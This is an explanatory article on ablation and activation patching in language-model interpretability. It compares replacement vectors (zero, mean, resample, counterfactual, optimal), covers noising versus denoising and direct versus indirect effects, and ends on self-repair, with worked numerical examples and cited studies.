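# Replacing layer outputs with fixed vectors to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour

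## How a layer's output is replaced and what is measured

Ablation and activation patching are two methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. In both, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the output of one part with a vector computed beforehand, runs the rest of the computation from there, and compares the answer with the model's normal one. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes.

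Researchers use the terms for these methods inconsistently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, and researchers use "ablation" for replacing an output with anything from zeros to an average. In the narrow sense, ablation replaces an output to remove its information about the current input, while activation patching writes an output recorded in one run of the model into another run. In both cases, the component is the part of the model whose output the researcher overwrites, and the replacement vector is what the researcher writes in its place.

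### How a transformer arrives at its next token

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers often study GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI transformer with 24 layers, each containing 16 attention heads and one feedforward layer.

The model starts by turning each token into a vector. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every later part adds its own output. (A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic.)

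An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and multiplies the result by a matrix. In the prompt "The capital of Poland is", the last position starts with only the vector for "is", so information about Poland can reach it only through attention. A feedforward layer (also called an FFN or MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

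If h is the residual stream at some position on entering a layer, a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its feedforward layer, then the stream on leaving the layer is

h + a₁ + … + aₙ + m

After the last layer, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token turns the stream into scores called logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the stream. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary.

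Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each component's output makes a separate contribution to every logit. This holds only "up to layer norm", as Heimersheim and Nanda put it, because the model rescales the stream before using it, by an amount that depends on the whole sum. The additive structure still makes replacement a natural operation, since the researcher can take one term out of the sum and put another in.

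### The intervention

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write M(x) for the model's output on input x and A(x) for the value that component A takes on that input. They write M_A(x, a) for the model's output on x when A's value is replaced with a and the model computes everything else as usual. Setting a to A(x) changes nothing, so M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x).

Replacing A's output with the fixed vector a leaves the outputs of earlier components unchanged. Later components keep their ordinary weights, but their input stream now contains a, so their outputs may change too. The final answer therefore reflects both the replacement and any changes it causes in later components.

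The researcher chooses which component to overwrite, from a single neuron to a whole layer, and at which token positions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) overwrote the entire residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to keep the computation manageable across 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The vector a may be zero, an average, an output from another input, or a constant found by optimisation. In activation patching it comes from a second run, and researchers usually pair a clean run with a corrupted one. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model can complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which lacks the information needed for "Paris". The researcher then repeats the corrupted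 run with one component's output taken from the clean run, and checks whether the model now predicts "Paris".

The effect of a replacement is a difference in some metric P:

effect = P(model with A replaced) − P(model)

In Li and Janson's version, P is a loss averaged over prompts for one task, so a positive effect means damage. They measure the loss against the intact model's own predictions, though others prefer to use the correct answers. The two measures can disagree when a component pulls the model towards mistakes. Removing that component lowers the loss against the correct answers but raises it against the model's own predictions, because any departure from them counts as damage.

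### What counts as a change in the answer

Four metrics come up again and again.

- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the token with the highest logit is the correct one.
- Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and falls without limit as the probability shrinks.
- Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".
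- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the correct token's place in the ordering by logit: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, and Variengien and Winsor use it as their main one. They add the probability of the correct token because accuracy doesn't show how far the top token was ahead of the others. Softmax divides the exponential of each token's logit by the same sum, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to their logit difference. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the task is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. The logit difference averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

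Where there is a clean and a corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda put the logit difference on a common scale. They take the patched run's value minus the corrupted run's, and divide by the clean run's value minus the corrupted run's. A result of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean run's logit difference in full. (Which metric to trust in practice is a separate matter.)

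### A small example

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two words and a residual stream of two coordinates. The final matrix uses the first coordinate as the logit of "Poland" and the second as the logit of "Warsaw". The prompt asks for the capital of Poland. Before the last feedforward layer the stream is (3, 1), so "Poland" has the higher logit. The layer adds (−2, 4), the stream becomes (1, 5), and the model answers "Warsaw".

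We now replace the layer's output, first with zeros and then with its average over a set of prompts. We assume this average is (−1, 3).

| | Normal run | Replaced with (0, 0) | Replaced with (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream | (1, 5) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Answer | Warsaw | Poland | Warsaw |
| Correct? | yes | no | yes |
| Logit difference, Warsaw minus Poland | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Probability of Warsaw | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
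| Log-probability of Warsaw | −0.02 | −2.13 | −0.13 |
| Reciprocal rank of Warsaw | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The effect of removing a layer has no single value, because it depends on what replaces the layer's output and which metric is used. In the first experiment, zeros remove everything the layer adds, which is a push of 6 from "Poland" towards "Warsaw", so a researcher who ran only this experiment would call the layer necessary for the answer. In the second, the average vector itself pushes by 4 in the same direction, so using it removes only a third of the layer's contribution. The logit difference falls from 4 to 2, but accuracy and reciprocal rank don't change, so a researcher who ran only this experiment and scored it by accuracy would call the layer irrelevant.

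The overwritten layer is the last one in the example, but a real model usually has later layers. The replacement may change their outputs too, and the addition above doesn't include those changes.

### Relational tasks and early decoding

Producing "Warsaw" when given "Poland" is a relational task, in which the model must produce the object that has a fixed relation to a given subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for instance (Space Needle, located in, Seattle).

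The relation from country to capital is roughly one-to-one, because each country has one capital and no two countries share it. Country to official language is many-to-one if we allow one language per country, since Austria and Germany both map to German. If we count every language spoken in a country, the relation is many-to-many, because a country can have several languages and a language can be spoken in several countries. Adding a fixed vector v to two subjects doesn't change the distance between them, since (s₁ + v) − (s₂ + v) = s₁ − s₂. This suits a one-to-one relation, where different subjects need different objects, but is a poor fit for a many-to-one relation, where the two subjects should end up in the same place. We should therefore expect problems with many-to-one relations, although the method could still work because two different vectors can give the same top token. *Language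 Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that the additive mechanism found in GPT-2 medium applied only to the one-to-one relations among the paper's nine tasks.

Researchers often convey the relation through examples in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, ask for the capital of France, give the answer "Paris", and then ask for the capital of Poland. The model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The example shows the format and the relation, but "Warsaw" is not in the prompt, so the model must have learned in training that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

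Early decoding shows how the model's answer changes from layer to layer. Because the residual stream has the same width at every layer, a researcher can apply the final matrix to it after any layer and see which token ranks highest at that point. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in a 2020 post and called it the logit lens. When Merullo and colleagues applied it to the Poland prompt in GPT-2 medium, the decoded tokens were nonsense in layers 0 to 11. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. The small example above imitates the change at layer 19.

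Early decoding shows that the top token changes at layer 19, but not whether the answer would have been different without that layer, since a later layer might have added "Warsaw" anyway. Testing this requires overwriting layer 19's output.

### Where the method comes from

Early work removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with zeros. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit this method to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, but Li and Janson list two more papers from the same year that used zeros, so it is hard to say which came first. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. They removed the 96 heads in the encoder (the half that processes the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only 8 of these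 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. When Michel and colleagues removed heads together, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the whole model without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply beyond that, so a head that can be removed alone may still belong to a group that the model needs.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a framework from statistics to language models. In the paper's illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The drug has an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator, and a direct effect by every other route. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between prompt and answer, and gender bias as the outcome. After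 "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the relative change from the first ratio to the second. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and gave that one component the value it has in the "man" prompt, which in the notation above is M_A(x, A(x′)). To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the component at its value from the "nurse" prompt. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 (for heads, they replaced the attention weights, not the output vectors). A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt under any number of interventions, whereas nobody in a drug trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

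Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts, in a procedure they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state to its clean value. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer with that state restored, minus its probability in the noisy run with nothing restored. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7 points. The average gain from restoring feedforward outputs at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the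 subject.

The way the prompt is corrupted affects how sharply this result picks out the middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the feedforward experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, they found the same clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak no longer stood out. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. They do not claim that noise inflates the results in general, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak.

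## Which vector to put in: zero, average, random sample or best constant

Researchers use five main kinds of replacement vector, each to answer a different question about the component. In the table, X′ is a prompt drawn at random from the same set as x, E is an average over prompts, and π is a rule that turns each prompt into a matched partner.

| Ablation | Model's output on prompt x | Question it answers |
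|---|---|---|
| Zero | M_A(x, 0) | What happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | M_A(x, μ), where μ = E[A(X′)] | What happens if it adds its average output on every prompt? |
| Resample | M_A(x, A(X′)) | What happens if its output comes from an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | M_A(x, A(π(x))) | What happens if its output comes from a near-copy of the prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer? |
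| Optimal | M_A(x, a*), where a* is the constant with the lowest average loss | How well can the model do with any fixed vector in this place? |

Zero ablation needs no data, which explains much of its popularity. Counterfactual ablation needs the most preparation, because someone has to design π for each task. For indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, π replaces the names with other random names. For "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a number above 89, π changes 89 to 01, so any year after 1801 is a correct ending. Every other token stays the same, so the replacement vector comes from the same position in an almost identical sentence.

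Some tasks don't allow pairs of prompts whose tokens line up. Li and Janson's example is "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts all later tokens by one place, so the output recorded at "a" in the second prompt would replace the output at "city" in the first. Resample ablation has the same weakness whenever prompts differ in structure. Li and Janson found that it did relatively little damage on the task about years, where all prompts share one template, and much more on indirect object identification, where they don't.

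### The average depends on the prompts and the positions

"Mean ablation" is an incomplete description until we know which prompts went into the mean. Suppose that an attention head adds the same vector on every prompt that asks for a capital, and that this vector raises the logits of all capital cities. An average over capital prompts contains the vector in full, so mean ablation leaves it in place and the head may look irrelevant. An average over ordinary web text contains little of it, and now the same head may look important. (Some heads do add vectors of this kind, and a later section describes what happens when researchers insert them on purpose.)

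Papers that use mean ablation average over different data, so their ablations remove different things. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, average over corrupted versions of the task's own prompts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses averages over natural text. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which is about adapting models to languages with little training data, uses averages over the source language.

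The researcher must also decide whether to take one average over all token positions or a separate one for each. Separate averages make sense when all prompts follow one template, because the fifth token, for example, then plays the same role in every prompt. They can go wrong when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts at each position and noticed that if only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is just that prompt's output. Mean ablation would then put back the information it was meant to remove. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

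They also left the first position alone under zero ablation. It holds a padding token that is the same for every prompt, so the outputs there carry no information about the input. But attention heads may read from that position when no other token stands out, and zeroing its outputs would break this.

### Zero ablation also removes the average

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give a simple way to see how the zero and mean versions differ. They split a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt:

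A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x).

Zero and mean ablation differ most for a component that adds the same large vector c whatever the input. Its average output is c, so mean ablation changes nothing and the measured effect is exactly 0. Zero ablation removes c, and the model may break down completely because its later components were trained with c always present. In a sense, the component is both vital, because the model needs c, and irrelevant, because c carries no information about the prompt. It can't be the part that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", because it adds the same vector for "France".

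Zero and mean ablation should therefore agree when a component's average is close to zero, and may disagree when it isn't. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. In seven models, the researchers looked for the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream after each layer) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. In models with averages near zero, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

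The choice also affected the experiment's most important comparison, between the selected units and random ones. Under zero ablation, removing the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.61% and removing random units reduced it by 1.68%. Under mean ablation, the reductions were 7.88% and 5.82%. The selected units still mattered more, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 4.5. Mean ablation did over three times as much damage to the random units as zero ablation did, contrary to the common view that it is the gentler method.

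In other cases the choice of vector makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads its mathematical ability depends on, and ablated the top five out of 1,024.

| Accuracy change, in points | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | −40.6 | −36.3 |
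| Arithmetic | −60.2 | −55.4 |
| General language benchmarks | −1.0 | −1.0 |

On the two maths tests, the columns differ by 4.3 and 4.8 points, but the standard deviations across repeated runs range from 4.3 to 9.4 points, so the differences could easily be noise. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. So most of the damage seems to come from losing δ(x), the part that varies with the prompt. The comparison is slightly biased because Bair and colleagues selected these heads by how much damage zeroing them did, so we would expect zeroing to show the larger drop.

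Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison of zero and mean ablation. For five models and six tasks, they extracted circuits, which are small sets of components that appear responsible for a behaviour, and measured accuracy on every task after removing each circuit. For circuits made of attention heads and feedforward layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. Their main finding, that removing a task's own circuit did about as much damage as removing another task's, held under both methods. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.80 or 0.86 depending on how they chose the neurons. In two Llama models, one kind of neuron circuit looked clearly less necessary under mean ablation. Removing it lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, and the difference, as a share of normal accuracy, was 0.48 and 0.49 with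 zeros but 0.39 and 0.36 with means. These experiments removed whole sets of components, so the agreement may not hold for a single head.

Park and colleagues had the opposite experience and so chose zero ablation. They wanted to know which attention heads a model needs for competition maths after training on reasoning. In a pilot experiment on two groups of five heads, mean ablation of either group reduced the score from about 60 to about 50, so it did not distinguish the groups. They argue that open-ended maths problems vary too much in length and content to give a meaningful average, and they present zero ablation only as a test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely.

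The point about averages is fair, but the pilot result is a weak reason to prefer zeros, because the two groups may matter equally. Zero ablation can also separate groups merely because one has larger averages. In Park and colleagues' smaller model, zeroing a group of heads associated with trivia questions reduced scores to 0 on all four benchmarks, three of which test maths. That looks more like the loss of something the whole model depends on than the loss of a reasoning skill, although they didn't test this.

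Results are even harder to interpret when nearly everything is replaced with zeros. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* includes an experiment that keeps a selected group of heads and zeroes all the others. The scores varied more than when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their means, and the paper suggests that a good score may reflect redundancy or the benefit of removing heads that interfered.

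### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson's account builds on the fact that replacing a component's output both removes that output and inserts something else. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement vector is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation isn't, because the altered prompt π(x) shares most of its tokens with the original prompt x, so the component's output on the altered prompt, A(π(x)), may still contain useful information about x.

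They then distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later components would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of information that is false or inconsistent. The inserted vector may make the model treat the prompt as a different one. Or it may conflict with what the other components have computed, so that later components receive a combination they never met in training. (The problem of such off-distribution states has its own section below.)

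A small example from Li and Janson shows how much loss can come from spoofing, which means giving the model false information, rather than from deleting true information. A model has only two possible prompts, x and x′, gives each a different answer with probability 1, and relies entirely on component A to distinguish them. We measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the ablated model's probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they diverge. If we could delete only A's information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert A(x′) when the prompt is x, the model gives the wrong answer with probability 1 and the loss is infinite. The true information is missing in both cases, so the additional loss comes entirely from spoofing.

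When we ask how important a component is, we usually want to measure the effect of deleting the information it carries. Every total ablation deletes all of that information, because the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. So if two total ablations give different losses, the difference must come from the replacements. Li and Janson conclude that we should use the ablation with the smallest loss.

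### The best constant

Optimal ablation replaces A(x) with the constant

a* = the vector a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where L is the loss measured against the intact model's own predictions. The best constant depends on the prompts in the average, so the researcher has to find a new one for each task.

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation gives a smaller loss. The argument is short:

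1. For a fixed vector a, let g(a) be the average loss over prompts with a in place of the component's output.
2. A total ablation draws its vector from some distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Its loss is therefore the average of g over that distribution.
3. An average is never smaller than the smallest value that goes into it, and by definition g(a*) is the smallest value of g.

The second step requires the vector to be independent of the prompt. Otherwise, we could replace A(x) with A(x) itself and get a loss of 0.

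No formula gives the best constant, a*, for a real model. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the vector in the direction that lowers the loss. The mean is already the best constant in one case, when the later computation is linear, so that the model's output is Wa + b, and the loss is squared distance. The error on prompt x is then W(a − A(x)), and its average squared size is smallest when a is the average of A(x). (W may vary between prompts, but it must be independent of A(x).) This justification for mean ablation depends on linearity, which transformers mostly lack.

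The table below compares three components in a model that chooses between two answers, to show what goes wrong without linearity. Each component outputs a single number. One always outputs 1, and the other two output +1 on a random half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. The logit difference between the two answers is 4 times the component's output in the "direct" columns and 4 times the square of the output in the "square" column. The entries are average losses, again measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

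| Replacement | Always 1, direct | +1 or −1, square | +1 or −1, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Resample | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Only the component in the last column supplies information that the model uses. Zero ablation gives 0.60 for all three components, so its results don't distinguish them.

In the middle column, the output varies between +1 and −1, but the later layers receive only its square, which is 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the component never produces, and this changes the square to 0, so the test shows damage even though no information in the output was used. Replacing the output with a constant 1 or −1 correctly shows no damage.

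Resampling also gives the right answer in the middle column but more than triples the loss in the last one. Half the time it inserts the wrong sign, and the model then assigns high probability to the wrong answer. The best constant there is 0, which makes the model assign equal probability to both answers.

### How much the choice matters in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ran the comparison on a real model, GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward layers in turn, under six methods. (Counterfactual mean ablation uses the component's average over the partner prompts.)

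| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the loss of the best constant, resampling between five and six times, and mean ablation three times. If the excess over the best constant is spoofing, then about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation at a typical component comes from spoofing rather than missing information.

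The last row compares how the methods rank the components by importance. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because its matched prompts keep conflicts with the rest of the model small, and they consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods for measuring deletion. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to this standard and zero ablation's is clearly the furthest from it, which matters when a paper ranks single heads by zeroing them.

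But agreement with counterfactual ablation doesn't prove that optimal ablation is right, and the two agree less than the last two columns suggest at first. Their losses are nearly equal at the median component, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. The gap between the averages must therefore come from a minority of components where the methods differ a lot. One plausible explanation is that these components carry the names, so a counterfactual vector would insert wrong names, which counts as spoofing, while a constant can avoid favouring any name.

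### Whether the best constant helps the model

Optimal ablation may make a component look less important than it is. The researcher fits the constant to make the loss small, so the constant may improve the model's predictions as well as stand in for the missing information.

Li and Janson's loss penalizes any departure from the intact model's predictions, so a constant can't score better by correcting the model's mistakes.

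A constant can, however, contain information about the set of prompts as a whole. If the task is to name a country's official language and the answer is "Spanish" on half of the prompts, a constant that raises the logit of "Spanish" will recover part of the model's performance without any information about the country. An average over the same prompts may do this too, but optimisation selects for it. One can check for this by fitting the constant on some prompts and measuring the loss on others with different answers.

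The most serious version is one that Li and Janson raise themselves: the best constant may bring into use a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. It is easy to construct a case. Let component A output two numbers, (s, 0), where s is +1 or −1 and decides the answer. A second component B also computes s, but later layers multiply B's output by A's second number, which is always 0, so B never has any effect. The logit difference is

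4 × (A's first number + A's second number × B's output)

The intact model takes its answer entirely from A. Mean ablation inserts (0, 0) and gives a loss of 0.60, as before. But the constant (0, 1) switches B on, which makes the logit difference 4s on every prompt and the loss 0. A would therefore count as unimportant under optimal ablation. The proof still holds, but it only guarantees the smallest loss, and we can't always infer from that what the intact model was doing.

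Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that could perform a sufficiently complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. Their argument is uncertain because trained models do seem to have spare capacity. Michel and colleagues could remove most heads of their translation model one at a time without noticeable harm.

Restrictions on the constant can reduce the problem. An attention head computes its result in a small space and then maps it into the residual stream with a matrix, which leaves many directions in the stream that it can never write to. Li and Janson fit the constant in the small space, which keeps it out of those directions. In the example, this would exclude (0, 1) if A's weights made a non-zero second number impossible, but not if A could produce one and never did. Then a researcher can compare a* with the outputs that the component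 produces on real prompts, or allow only weighted averages of such outputs. In the example, allowing only weighted averages leaves the vectors between (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The best of these is (0, 0), which brings the loss back to 0.60.

The risk grows when a researcher ablates many components together, because each has its own fitted constant. Li and Janson also searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by ablating everything outside a chosen set of connections between components. With 1,000 connections left for indirect object identification, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested, but we would see the same numbers if the constants were making up for missing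 parts of the circuit. As a precaution, they used one constant for each component instead of one for each connection, partly because separate constants might add to the model's computational capacity.

A low loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the model can do the task without information from the component, but not that it normally does. A high loss is stronger evidence that the model uses the information, since even the best constant could not replace it. Some spoofing may still remain, because no constant is neutral if every possible output of the component points strongly to some particular input.

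Training a model with dropout can make zero a neutral value. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that information is missing, and zero ablation then measures deletion more accurately. Li and Janson see two drawbacks. Retraining produces a different model from the one we wanted to understand, and dropout encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to find the part responsible for a behaviour.

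## Removing a component and restoring it answer different questions

In a removal experiment, a researcher overwrites a component's output in a run where the model answers correctly and checks whether it still does. In a restoration experiment, the researcher takes a corrupted run, writes in the component's output from the clean run, and checks whether the right answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. All the ablations compared above are removals, while causal tracing is a restoration.

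Removing a component tests whether the model needs its output to give the answer, while restoring it tests whether that output is enough to bring the answer back when the model runs on a corrupted prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes removal as the default way to measure a component's importance. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used restoration on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to study how models answer multiple-choice questions.

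### Necessary and sufficient components

We can't infer the effect of restoring a component from the effect of removing it, or the reverse. Suppose two attention heads each output 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later layer combines the two numbers into the logit difference. The table compares a model that takes the larger number with one that takes the smaller.

| Logit difference | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
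|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, one head removed | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, one head restored | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, both heads restored | 4 | 4 |

Suppose two heads each output 4, and removing a head sets its output to 0. If the model takes the larger output, removing either head changes nothing, because the other still outputs 4, but removing both lowers the result by 4. A researcher who removes heads one at a time would call both irrelevant, although restoring either one after both are removed brings back the full result. If the model takes the smaller output, removing either head lowers the result by 4, but restoring only one after both are removed brings back nothing.

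Removal misses a component when another can take its place, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Restoration misses a component that works only in combination with another, which they compare to an AND gate. In a real model, the OR case may be several heads that do the same job in parallel, and the AND case may be a later head that depends on an earlier one.

Restoring a component can also bring back a behaviour when that component does little of the computation behind it. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head has no effect, because the position still holds a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron fully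 restores "Prize", even though the neuron's inputs are still wrong, because its clean output already reflects the earlier computation. For the same reason, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always brings back the answer, but gives no information about how the model found it.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component's output can affect the answer through its own term in the final sum or by changing what later components compute. Researchers therefore distinguish three effects of replacing it:

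- The total effect is the change in the answer when later components recompute their outputs as usual. An ordinary ablation measures this.
- The direct effect is the change when the researcher makes the replacement only in the final sum and keeps every later component's output at its normal value.
- The indirect effect is the change when later components receive the replacement but the final sum still contains the original output.

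For example, a head might add 3 to the logit difference, and a later feedforward layer might respond to the head's output by subtracting 2. Removing the head has a direct effect of −3, but the later layer also stops subtracting 2, which is an indirect effect of +2. The total effect is −1, so an ordinary ablation makes the head look much less important than its direct contribution suggests.

Only components at the last token position can directly affect the next token, since those at earlier positions must act through attention.

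The term "indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. In causal tracing and the work on function vectors described later, the component is itself the mediator between prompt and answer, so its "indirect effect" includes every path from the component onwards. In this section's terms, that is a total effect.

Some researchers calculate the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total instead of measuring it separately, as in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025). The two methods give the same result when effects add up, but they can differ because the model rescales the stream before the final matrix.

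In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured all three effects for a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They took 128 passages from The Pile, a large training dataset, and found the places where ablating the head made predictions worse. They calculated how much of the added loss came from places where the correct next token was the successor of an earlier one.

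| Share of added loss from successor prompts | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect effect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total effect | 27% | 30% |

The path matters far more here than the replacement vector. Successor prompts account for about a third of what the head contributes directly, but only about 6% of what it contributes through later components. A researcher who measured only the indirect effect would hardly describe this as a successor head. Gould and colleagues also conclude that the direct effect is the largest of the three, but these percentages don't show that, because each is a share of a different total. (There is also some doubt about the labels. The paper's main text describes the direct measurement in words that match the appendix's procedure for the indirect one.)

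When an indirect effect is large, the next step is to find the later component through which it acts. In path patching, the researcher changes the input of one later component and leaves the others' inputs unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can distinguish a component A that affects the answer only through B from one that affects the answer directly, with B strengthening or weakening its contribution. The two cases look the same under ordinary patching.

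### Self-repair

In the example above, the head supplied 3, but removing it caused a drop of only 1. Self-repair is when later components change in ways that make up for an ablated one. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. When they ablated the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, other heads did some of the copying instead.

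McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in factual recall. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and feedforward layer, they measured the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token. They then ablated the layer by substituting its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers it fell by less than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to fall by at least that much, since an ablation may also disrupt later layers.

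To find out why, they compared the direct contributions of all later layers before and after each ablation. After they ablated an attention layer, two things changed:

- A later attention layer often contributed more than before. In the examples they show, this was layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.
- Late feedforward layers, which normally push the top token's logit down, pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues call the normal behaviour erasure.

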